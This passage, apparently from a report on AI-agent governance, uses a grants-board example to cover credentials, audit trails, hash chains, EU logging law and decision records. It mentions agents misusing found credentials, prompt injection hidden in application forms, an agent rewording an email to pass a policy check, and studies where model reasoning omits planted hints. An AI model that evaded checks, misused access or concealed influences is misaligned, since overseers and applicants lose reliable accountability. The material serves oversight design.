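3. To record a recommendation, the instance sends a request to the grants database along with the credential, and signs the request with its own private key.
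4. The database checks the board's signature on the credential, checks the request's signature against the instance's public key, confirms that the credential has neither expired nor been cancelled, and looks for the requested action on the permitted list.
5. If every check succeeds, the database stores the recommendation with all the identifiers. If the instance tries to enter a final rejection, the database refuses, because the mandate does not permit one.

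An auditor can trace a request from its signature to the instance, from the instance's credential to the mandate, and from the mandate's entry in the register to the board and a named person.

Many agents work without a signature like the one in step 3. They carry an API key or a bearer token, a string of characters that gives whoever presents it access to a service. NIST notes that these strings do not prove identity and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Because step 3 requires a signature, a thief who copied the board's credential would still need the instance's private key.

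The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) also proposes binding the agent's identity to a signature of its current code and model, and checking that signature whenever the agent performs a critical operation. This would expose an unannounced update if the board held the model on its own machines. A board that rents a model over the internet never sees the model file, so it has to trust the supplier to report the version correctly.

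#### Passing authority on

Agents also hand work to other agents. The grants agent might ask a specialist agent to check an applicant's accounts, but that should not give the specialist the power to recommend rejection. Some credentials enforce this limit mathematically. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that each handover can narrow the permissions but cannot widen them. However, in some systems an AI model chooses the initial permissions, and limiting the handovers does not correct a bad initial choice.

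*Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a maximum length for the chain of handovers, and grants that are valid only if several principals approve them. Requiring several approvals suits a board well, since the credential server could reject a mandate until four members had signed it. A limit on total spending is harder to enforce, because three instances can each stay within the limit but exceed it together. To prevent this, the protocol in *Provable Authority* reserves part of the limit before each action and then issues a credential that works only once. The protocol also looks up the agent's authority in the same versioned record that governs human delegates, so the board would not need to keep two registers.

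All of this assumes that someone records the delegation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that delegation between agents is often implicit, with the software inferring authority from an instruction or the current session. When that happens, an auditor has no record of the delegation to check.

### What a valid signature cannot prove

A valid signature proves that someone used the right key, but not who used it. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign actors stole a commercial signing key, forged tokens with it and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. Agents can misuse credentials too. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with each other, according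 to Biometric Update.

The signature also doesn't show who gave the order. Biometric Update's *Indicio* covers a hypothetical case from a webinar by Indicio, which sells digital credentials. Sarah lets her household AI assistant watch her frequent flyer account, and it redeems 120,000 of her miles. Her husband may have asked about a flight, or a stranger may have hijacked the account, but the airline can confirm only that the miles are gone. On the grants board, an applicant might hide an instruction to the agent inside an application form. If the agent obeyed it, the recommendation would still carry a valid signature.

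The signer may also have lacked the legal power to grant the authority described in the credential. Even if Kazakhstan's Government had issued SKAI a flawless credential for its vote, the regulator's objection that only natural persons may be directors would be just as strong.

Some terms of a mandate can't be written as permissions. *Overlaying Governance* notes that it is easier to restrict which resources an agent can reach than to restrict everything it might do. The grants database can keep the agent out of the field for final decisions, but it can't enforce the ban on drafting the board's reasons if an officer copies the agent's analysis into a letter. The signature also doesn't show whether a recommendation is good, so all 240 recommendations from the faulty update could pass every check.

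### Organisational identifiers and NIST's project

South and colleagues describe an agent acting for a specific human user, but the grants agent acts for a board. An outsider, such as a bank that pays out the grants, needs to know that the board exists and that whoever signed the mandate had the authority to sign for it. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for companies and other organisations. The verifiable version, the vLEI, puts the code in a digitally signed credential and can also link a person to a role in the organisation.

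In November 2026, Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* mentioned the vLEI as continuing work on organisational identity and delegated authority. This does not show that the bank could use one to check an agent's mandate today. The same article reports that Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated existing public infrastructure as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. In her ratings, confirming that a particular action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built". These are one specialist's ratings, but they suggest that the board should not wait for a national system to perform the check its own database has to make in step 4.

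NIST's work is at a similarly early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked industry basic questions: what information an agent's identity must include, whether that information should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's. It proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth, which lets one service grant another limited access, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. NIST received around 650 responses. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, says that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST begins such a project.

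In October, NIST published ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Harold Booth and three co-authors. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, under these tenets each agent has its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. The chain from signature to register gives the grants board this traceable identity. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not meet every tenet. It plans a practice guide with example implementations, but on its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, still describes the project as "potential" and invites comments.

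The "SI" in that title stands for super intelligence, the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use for AI. Anyone who searches for the NIST project under one name will miss some of the documents filed under the other.

The February paper left out agents from untrusted outside sources. The later tenets also cover consumer uses. This matters to a grants board because applicants may soon use agents to fill in their forms.

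### An identifier scheme for the grants board

Suppose the faulty update goes live before work starts on day 21 of the round, and the agent screens applications in numerical order. Application 481 is then the first the new model processes. The agent recommends rejection, and the programme officer confirms it.

| Field | Value for application 481 | The board issues a new identifier when |
|---|---|---|
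| Agent | AGT-1 | it creates another seat |
| Instance | INS-061 | a copy of the program starts |
| Model version | MOD-2 | the supplier changes the model in any way |
| Configuration | CFG-1 | someone changes the instructions, criteria, settings or tools in a way that could alter a result |
| Principal | ORG-1 | a different body takes over the grants |
| Mandate | MAN-1 | it passes a new resolution |
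| Decision | DEC-0481 | the officer or the board decides an application |

The board never reuses identifiers and keeps the names of people and suppliers out of them. It records the accountable person's name in the mandate's register entry, so her successor can take over without a change to the agent's identifier. Eichholtzer's list of what every grant of authority should record would add three items to the mandate: whether the agent must act jointly with others, whether the grant is still in force, and whether the agent may delegate further.

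With these fields in place, one query finds the affected applications:

```
SELECT DISTINCT application
FROM screening_records
WHERE model_version = 'MOD-2';
```

The query returns every application with at least one screening record from the faulty model. DISTINCT removes duplicates, in case an instance crashed and screened the same form twice. The result is the 240 applications numbered 481 to 720. The board can check this total against the instance identifiers. Three copies a day for ten days makes 30 instances, INS-061 to INS-090, with eight applications each. If the query returned 232, the board would know to look for an instance whose records were missing.

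If the records held only the agent's name, the same search would return all 1,200 applications, five times as many to re-examine. Searching by date would work here because all three copies changed overnight on a known date, but it would fail if the supplier had updated one copy at a time.

The query also works only if someone has entered MOD-2, and no one will know to do that if the supplier doesn't report the change. The contract should therefore require notice of every model change and let the board stay on a fixed version. The board could also run the same 20 old applications through the agent each morning and compare the results. Language models vary a little from run to run, so a small difference wouldn't show that the model had changed, but a large one would justify pausing the day's screening and asking the supplier for an explanation. If the board learns of a change only later, the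 supplier's deployment history can show which model each of the 150 instances used. The board can then add the right version to each record as a dated correction.

### Privacy, cost, registries and missing humans

After a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what doing so means for the people they act for. The answer is fairly easy for the grants board's own agent, because it acts for a public body with public money. But if an applicant's agent presents the same key to every funder, the funders can compare records and work out where else she has applied. Biometric Update reports that Indicio has warned of a similar risk for travellers using booking sites. The board only needs to know that the agent acts for this applicant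 in this round, so it could accept an identifier that works nowhere else.

The work of identifying agents depends less on the number of identities than on how much human judgement they require. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports more than 80 machine identities for every human one in businesses, though that figure includes service accounts, access tokens and automated workflows as well as agents. Software can issue most of these with almost no effort, including the grants board's 150 instance numbers. But people must still make judgements such as whether a reworded instruction could alter a result. A small board that edits its instructions weekly may find this tedious and stop doing it. People will then trust configuration identifiers that are no longer reliable, which is worse than having none.

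A central registry of approved agents gives a service one place to shut off a bad agent. But the company running the registry can see every check and charge for each one, and if its system fails, every agent that depends on it stops. Indicio, which makes this argument, sells an alternative, but the risks are real. Decentralised identifiers, a web standard that Kurtz and Krawiecka describe, need no central registration authority. They can show that the same key-holder has come back, but somebody still has to vouch for who that is. Signed credentials also let a service check an agent's authority while offline, though an offline check will miss a cancellation made since the last update. The objection to a central registry is weaker within one institution, since the board already sees everything its agent does.

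An identifier can also be precise yet lead to no human. Kantara's list of risks includes orphaned identities, which remain after an institution has retired the agent. The accountable person may also leave while her agent keeps running, and an applicant who traces a rejection to her name will then find no one in the post. The credential server can prevent this by refusing to issue credentials under any mandate whose accountable person has left the post. Screening would then stop the next morning unless the board had already named her successor.

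## Keeping an audit trail that can be trusted

The grants board can find the 240 applications that the faulty model screened only if it recorded every screening and nobody has changed the records since. The board therefore has to choose which events to record before the round begins, and store the records in a way that exposes later changes.

### What to record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was running, which instructions it had and who approved its release. At many organisations, these facts are scattered across configuration files, testing tools and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues want the same record to hold technical events,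 approvals and waivers of the usual controls.

On the grants board, the trail could cover these events:

| Event | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The application form as the agent received it | Did the agent get the whole form? |
| Retrieved document | A report on the applicant's earlier award | Was it about the right applicant? |
| Instructions | The criteria and settings in force | Had someone changed the criteria? |
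| Tool call | A search of the awards database, with its result | Did the search fail? |
| Message between agents | A request to a specialist agent to check accounts, and the reply | Where did a wrong figure come from? |
| Output | The recommendation and the reasons given | What did the officer have in front of her? |
| Human edit | The officer corrects a budget figure | Which words are hers? |
| Approval | The officer confirms a rejection | Who decided, and when? |
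| Override | The officer sends an application to the board against the agent's advice | How often do people depart from the advice? |

Failed attempts belong in the audit trail too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy or found a way around it.

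Here is an entry for the agent's recommendation on application 481, assuming that the supplier had reported the new model version:

```
{
  "entry":          "LOG-04817",
  "time":           "day 21, 09:12:44",
  "event":          "recommendation",
  "application":    "481",
  "agent":          "AGT-1",
  "instance":       "INS-061",
  "model_version":  "MOD-2",
  "configuration":  "CFG-1",
  "principal":      "ORG-1",
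  "mandate":        "MAN-1",
  "used":           ["FORM-0481", "SEARCH-0481"],
  "produced":       "REC-0481",
  "content_hash":   "(code calculated from the recommendation)",
  "previous_hash":  "(code of the entry before)",
  "hash":           "(code of this entry)"
}
```

A real entry would give the full date. The decision's identifier, DEC-0481, first appears in a later entry, when the officer confirms the rejection. Any correction would be a new entry that refers to LOG-04817, so the original stays unchanged.

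Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar core of fields for every event, to which each sector can add rules. One of their example rules requires an approval before any deployment. On the grants board, software could apply this rule on the morning of day 21 and report that MOD-2 was running without an approval. However, their design mostly follows a model from training through to deployment and monitoring. The board also needs to record what an agent does while it works, such as retrying a failed step or passing a task to another agent, and Nian and colleagues point out that the design lacks event types for this.

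The agent must not be able to write to its own log, because a faulty or manipulated agent could then omit or change the entries that would expose the problem.

### Flat logs and provenance graphs

A flat log lists events in chronological order, but it doesn't show whether a later event relied on an earlier one.

Suppose the board let its agent keep a shared file of notes. On day 25 the faulty model writes a misleading note about typical project costs, NOTE-17. The board restores the old model after day 30, but on day 35 instance INS-104 reads the note while screening application 830. A search for MOD-2 returns the usual 240 applications and misses this one, because MOD-1 screened it. (The board in the running example keeps no such file, so its list of 240 is complete.)

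A provenance graph records these dependencies as links. The usual standard is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has three basic classes: entities, which are pieces of data; activities, which use and produce data; and agents, the people or software responsible for activities. The path to application 830 looks like this:

```
screening on day 25 (MOD-2)  --generated-->  NOTE-17
NOTE-17  --used by-->  screening of application 830 (MOD-1)
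screening of application 830  --generated-->  REC-0830
```

A program can start from everything MOD-2 produced and follow the links forward until none are left, or start from a suspicious recommendation and work back to the original data. A flat log allows the same searches only if its entries list what each step used and produced, as the sample entry does. A program that follows those references is in effect building the graph. If the entries contain only times and actions, the board can only guess at the links.

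*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents by adding classes for the agent itself, each tool use, each model call, and the prompt and response involved. The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics simulation scores the options for the next one, and an agent built on GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice influences the next, so one error can spread through the rest of the print, which may have thousands of layers. The paper's example queries trace a choice back to the sensor data and prompt behind it, or forward to every later choice it influenced.

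Souza and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, and they do not report how much overhead the recording adds or how often a trace is complete. Their first version records only the agent's identifier and name and the model's name, provider and settings, so it would not reveal an unannounced update by the supplier.

A link in the graph also does not prove influence. Even if INS-104 read NOTE-17, it might have given the same recommendation without it. The graph gives the board a reason to look at application 830 again, but a person still has to find out whether the note changed the recommendation.

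### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

A hash function turns any file into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each hash is calculated from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. A hash of the entry's content alone would offer little protection, because anyone who altered the entry could replace its hash too. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

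| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | INS-061 receives application 481 | START | 7c1e |
| 2 | INS-061 recommends rejection | 7c1e | b420 |
| 3 | Programme officer confirms rejection | b420 | 3f9a |

Suppose someone wants the officer to take the blame and changes entry 2 to "INS-061 recommends an award". An auditor can check the chain as follows:

1. She recalculates the hash of entry 2 from the altered content and gets e85d. The stored hash is b420, so she has found the change.
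2. If the forger has replaced the stored hash with e85d, entry 2 passes. But entry 3 still gives b420 as the previous hash, so the chain breaks there.
3. If the forger has corrected entry 3 as well, its own hash changes from 3f9a to 91c6. The forged chain is now consistent from beginning to end.
4. She compares the last hash with a copy that the board sent her when it wrote entry 3. Her copy reads 3f9a, which exposes the forgery.

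The outside copy in step 4 is easy to forget. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the trail, but without an outside copy this check catches only careless forgers. Someone who controls the whole file can recalculate every hash, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues suggest stronger protection, including digital signatures and an outside time-stamping service, but the software they published to demonstrate the design relies on the chain alone.

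The grants board could email the day's last hash to its auditor every evening. Nobody could then rewrite that day's entries unnoticed, though someone could still alter them before the email went out.

#### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

To check entry 481 against the last hash in a chain, an auditor needs every entry after it. An applicant who wants proof that her own entry is in the official record can't check it this way, because the board can't send her other people's files. A Merkle tree lets the board prove that her entry is in the record without sending those files.

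Each of the round's 1,200 recommendations has one entry. The board hashes every entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 600 hashes. It repeats this to get 300, 150, 75, 38, 19, 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1. When a level has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unpaired. The board publishes the final hash, called the root.

The applicant then receives her own entry and one neighbouring hash from each of the 11 levels below the root. She hashes her entry, joins the result to the first neighbour, hashes the pair, and continues up the tree. If the final hash matches the published root, her entry was in the tree when the board published that root. The 11 neighbouring hashes are called an inclusion proof and, at 32 bytes each, total 352 bytes.

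Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. If the trail had ten entries for each application, or 12,000 altogether, a proof would need at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

The neighbouring hashes can still leak information when entries are short and predictable. The applicant could hash "application 482: reject" and see whether the result matches the first neighbouring hash she received. To prevent this, the board should add a long random value, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it.

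### What an intact trail does not prove

A hash protects an entry from the moment the board calculates it, but doesn't show that the entry was true. If the officer confirms a rejection without opening the file, the trail still records a valid approval. If an entry contains the agent's stated reasons, the hash protects the wording but doesn't show that those reasons produced the recommendation.

An intact trail may be incomplete. If a software error stops the board from recording database searches, the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain. The best check is to compare the trail with records that someone else keeps. The grants database should contain 24 recommendations for each working day, and the supplier's bill should show roughly as many model calls as the trail does. Nian and colleagues note that an auditor may be unable to tell whether a step never happened or went unrecorded.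 Telling the difference may require entries that mark the start and end of each stage.

Protecting a log later does not repair it because, as Nian and colleagues explain, signing it today cannot show that nobody changed it yesterday. Identifiers also need repeated checks. Case shows that they can pass an audit and later fail it with no change to the existing records, because newly added history reveals that two things the software had treated as separate were the same.

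### Testing whether the trail is good enough

Nian and colleagues argue that an agent system cannot be accountable unless it is auditable, meaning that it leaves enough reliable evidence for someone to reconstruct and judge what happened. They divide auditability into five properties.

| Property | Auditor's question | How the grants board could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The trail shows that the agent searched the awards database, but not what it searched for |
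| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The trail omits a failed attempt and the retry |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | No entry gives the model version |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The trail shows which agent made an error, but not who gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Staff can edit old entries without leaving a mark |

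Nian and colleagues define measures for each property. Action recoverability has two measures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the average share of necessary details preserved for those recorded actions. Suppose a screening involves five relevant actions and the trail contains four. Three of these are complete, but the fourth has only one of its three necessary details. Coverage is 4/5, or 0.8, and fidelity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3)/4, or about 0.83. Even with these scores, the missing action could be the one needed to resolve a complaint. They leave each institution to set its own thresholds and give no guidance on choosing them.

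Their treatment of rules is more immediately useful. An auditor who checks a rule against the record may find that the system complied, that it broke the rule, or that nobody can tell. If no entry contains a detail that the rule depends on, nobody can tell, however many entries there are. For example, the grants mandate forbids new model versions without written approval, so a trail without a version field would not show whether the agent obeyed. Before the round, the board should therefore go through the mandate clause by clause and check that the trail has the fields to test each one. This works only for clauses that a machine can check. A rule against revealing anything that could identify an applicant would still need human judgement.

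One scale for evidence integrity runs from 0 to 3. At level 0 anyone can change an entry undetected, at level 1 entries can only be added, at level 2 a hash chain links them, and at level 3 they also have digital signatures that outsiders can check. Even at level 3, the auditor still needs a separate copy of the last hash, because a board that holds the signing key could rewrite its trail and sign it again.

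#### The measurements in *Auditable Agents*

The evidence that existing agents fall short is indirect. Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. These are security weaknesses rather than gaps in logging, but an insecure system is unlikely to keep reliable records. The count is also rough. When they ran a newer version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it flagged 680 problems, and automatic sorting classed 615 as probable false alarms.

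Evidence from a program called Aegis suggests that agents can keep good records with little delay. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

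If the grants agent made five tool calls per application, or 6,000 in a round, this delay would add about 50 seconds to 50 days of work. But at the same error rate, Aegis would wrongly flag about 72 calls, or roughly three every two days, and someone would have to deal with them. Staff time is therefore likely to cost the board more than computing time.

A further experiment tested whether an auditor can tell which agent wrote which passage when the logs are missing. The method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, which someone with the right key can later detect. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed every agent's identity from the material, accuracy fell to between 22% and 24%. Other methods attributed at most 4% correctly, but a tribunal could hardly base a finding on either figure.

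All of these measurements come from the researchers' own tools, and none covers commercial agents. No one audited a working system from start to finish. A buyer can still use the paper's "Auditability Card", six questions covering the five properties and what happens when logs are missing. The grants board could require suppliers to answer them in their bids.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, although the Act's logging duties do not apply yet. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, lists three purposes for the logs: detecting risks and significant changes to the system, letting the provider monitor it after sale, and letting the institution that uses it monitor its operation.

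The Act lists what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events to log to serve the three purposes. Article 12 does not require a hash chain or any other particular protection against tampering.

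Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the institution that uses the system. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other EU or national law (particularly data protection law) provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

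Six months would be too short a time for the grants board to keep its audit trail. Screening alone takes ten weeks, and an applicant may then have to wait for a decision, complain and go to court. The board should keep the trail until the last deadline for a challenge has passed and the auditors have finished with the round's accounts.

Both duties also cover only logs that the organisation controls. If the board rents its agent over the internet, the supplier may hold most of the detailed logs. The contract should require the supplier to send copies regularly, ideally every day, so that the board still has its evidence if the two fall into dispute.

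The Act may not cover the grants agent, because research grants probably fall outside its high-risk list. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, so it would probably include an agent that helps a tribunal apply the law. A body outside the Act can still treat these articles as a minimum.

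#### The unfinished logging standard

An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to supply the technical detail. According to VDE's summary of the 2025 draft, systems should log routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Error entries should record the failed operation, any retries and fallbacks, and whether someone escalated the problem. The draft also requires rules on who may read, write or delete logs, but doesn't impose a fixed format.

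Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international logging standard had reached the final-draft stage. A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one connects it to the AI Act. StandICT.eu's undated listing, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still describes the international standard as a final draft. The planned European publication dates are 30 May 2027 for the companion standard (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*) and 14 June 2027 for the logging standard (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*).

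Those dates could change. CEN and CENELEC (2025), two European standards bodies, announced an exceptional measure that allows AI standards to be published without a final vote if the enquiry succeeds. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already identified.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, after a standard is published, the Commission reviews whether it reflects the Act, then submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Only after it is listed is a provider that follows the standard presumed to comply with the law. Until then, the grants board can ask its supplier to record the events specified in the draft, but a claim of certified compliance would mean little.

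### Erasure, secret deliberations and cost

A trail that nobody can alter conflicts with data protection law, which limits how long institutions may keep personal data and lets people ask for it to be deleted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has exceptions, including for tasks carried out under official authority and for legal claims. The grants board could probably rely on these while a challenge remains possible, but not forever. If the board had copied each applicant's CV into the chain, it could not later delete a CV without breaking every link that followed.

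The board can avoid this by storing the documents separately and putting only a salted hash of each one in the trail. When the retention period ends, it deletes the document, the salt and the list that connects application numbers to names. The chain still passes every check, and it still shows that the officer confirmed a rejection on day 21. But nobody can find out what the form contained, so the board has to be sure it no longer needs the evidence. Before it designs the trail, the board should also settle the legal question of whether the leftover hash still counts as personal data.

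Ojewale and colleagues similarly recommend logging hashes and redacted summaries, and keeping fuller records elsewhere under stricter access. They also propose signed references for organisations that will not share their logs. For example, the grants agent's supplier could publish a signed reference to its tests of MOD-2, which would let an auditor confirm later that the supplier had not swapped the results. Nian and colleagues list similar techniques but acknowledge they have not established which ones keep enough detail for an audit.

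Secret deliberations are harder to reconcile with logging. Secrecy was one of the Quebec court's reasons for requiring the arbitrator to write his award personally. If a tribunal member asks an agent how the case would look without one witness's evidence, the logged question reveals what the member was thinking. Members who expect the losing side to read their questions may stop asking them or turn to a private chatbot that leaves no record with the tribunal.

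A tribunal could log everything the agent does while preparing the file, then record only the time and the document involved once deliberation begins. This follows Ojewale and colleagues' general preference for metadata over full text, but metadata can also be revealing, since a search of one party's accounts ten minutes before the vote suggests what the panel was discussing. Alternatively, the tribunal could encrypt the exchanges, add their hashes to the chain immediately, and give the key to someone outside the panel who may release it only on a court's order. This would give members more protection and still let a reviewing court see the full exchange if necessary, but members would have to trust the person with the key. A grants board needs less secrecy than a court, so it could reasonably log more.

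The trail also records how staff work, including how quickly the programme officer confirms each rejection. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs as an excuse to surveil workers, and say access to the logs should be limited and recorded. The board needs the officer's times to check whether she is really reviewing the rejections. The board could tell her this in advance and keep the times out of her performance appraisal.

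Storage is a minor expense for an institution of this size. At two kilobytes each, the 12,000 entries in a round would need 24 megabytes, less than many phone videos. Keeping another 100 kilobytes of text with each entry would bring the total to about 1.2 gigabytes. Ojewale and colleagues are more concerned about systems that run continuously and can produce millions of records, too many to read without software to summarise and search them.

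The grants board will probably spend more on the people who check the trail. An auditor could pick ten applications a week, 100 over the round, and follow each one from the form to the decision. If a search result or approval was missing, the board could fix the logging while most of the round was still to come.

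## Writing a decision record that can be checked

The audit trail for application 481 contains the form, the database search, the agent's recommendation and the programme officer's confirmation, in order and unaltered. It doesn't include the officer's reasons for refusing the application, so an auditor has to work them out herself. An account of a decision has to connect the evidence to the result through reasons that somebody adopted, which a list of events doesn't do.

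*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes a sample log from an agent that writes emails for a company. The entries record that a language model wrote an email, that the condition for asking a human had arisen, and that the agent was waiting for a reply. A reader can tell that the agent asked for approval at the right moment, but not whether the email was correct or what the human should have checked. The paper also recommends a "decision journal" that records the input sources, the policy conditions and the model's reasoning.

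A decision record is ready for audit when a reviewer who was not there can find eight things in it: the question, the criteria, the evidence and where to find it, the agent's recommendation, the evidence against the result, each human's position, the reasons adopted, and who could have overruled the decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a similar record for AI laboratories and for companies that use AI in their own decisions. Their record also includes what happened afterwards, but they want the rest of it to exist before anyone acts on the decision. If staff log an objection only after that, the record shows that someone heard it, but not that it could have changed the decision.

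### Two records of the same rejection

Here is a poor record of the decision on application 481:

> The application does not sufficiently meet the programme's criteria. There are concerns about the timetable and the applicant's track record. Staff reviewed the AI-assisted screening.

This text would fit hundreds of other applications, so a reviewer has nothing to check. A good record of the same rejection could look like this:

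| Item | Entry for DEC-0481 |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the application meet the conditions for going to the board? |
| Criteria | CFG-1. Criterion 4: projects last at most 24 months. Criterion 7: every partner signs a letter of support. Criterion 9: no overdue reports on earlier awards. |
| Evidence | FORM-0481, page 3: the project lasts 30 months. FORM-0481, annexes: one partner, no letter. SEARCH-0481: final report on an earlier award missing. |
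| Agent's recommendation | REC-0481, from MOD-2: reject under criteria 4, 7 and 9 |
| Contrary evidence | FORM-0481, page 11: the last six months are unpaid writing-up. Awards file: the "missing" report arrived on time, under an old reference number. |
| Human positions | Programme officer: agrees on criteria 4 and 7, disagrees on criterion 9 |
| Reasons adopted | The 24-month limit covers the whole project, paid or unpaid. The partner's letter is missing. Either ground is enough for rejection. |
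| Who could have overruled | The officer, by sending the application to the board; afterwards, the board |

A reviewer who thinks that unpaid months should not count towards the limit can see exactly where she disagrees with the officer. She can also tell that the officer opened the awards file, because the officer found a report there that the agent had missed.

The officer confirms an average of 18 rejections a day, so at ten minutes per record she would spend three hours a day writing records. Software can fill in the criteria, the identifiers and the agent's recommendation. The officer has to add the contrary evidence, her own position and the reasons, which the mandate does not let the agent draft.

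#### Naming every ground

The record states that either ground is enough for refusal, because an applicant who knew only about the duration might cut her project to 24 months, reapply, and be refused again for the missing letter. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies this problem in explanations written by language models. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact makes it ineligible. The model's explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but it mentions only the assets, so a family that followed it would be refused again.

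Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models, using seven sets of rules from software access control and US benefits. In 37% of 17,859 refusal explanations that stated at least one true reason in full, the person would still have been refused after changing everything the explanation cited. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped every openly available model that had room to improve. The test cases deliberately included many refusals with several grounds, so 37% is not an estimate for real benefit offices. The method also needs exact rules, so it would suit the 24-month limit but not a judgement that a project is weak.

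### Why the agent's explanation may be wrong

The good record quotes the agent's three grounds, but the board should not assume that those grounds led to the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it describes what led to the answer. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), models' explanations may not be faithful because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without information about how that process worked.

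#### Experiments with planted hints

In the classic experiment, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

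Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and had another AI model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

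The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 influenced answers, and the hint was acknowledged in the reasoning for 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A different judging method gave 82.6% overall, so the exact level is uncertain. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. The programme officer would normally read the final answer, so the board should store the reasoning as well, if the supplier provides it.

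Telling the agent to disclose what influenced it may not help much. Mehta ran 9,154 trials on 11 models in December 2025 for *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). Without special instructions, the models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%). Explicitly telling them to look for and report hints raised the rate to 100%, but the models also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of control trials that contained none.

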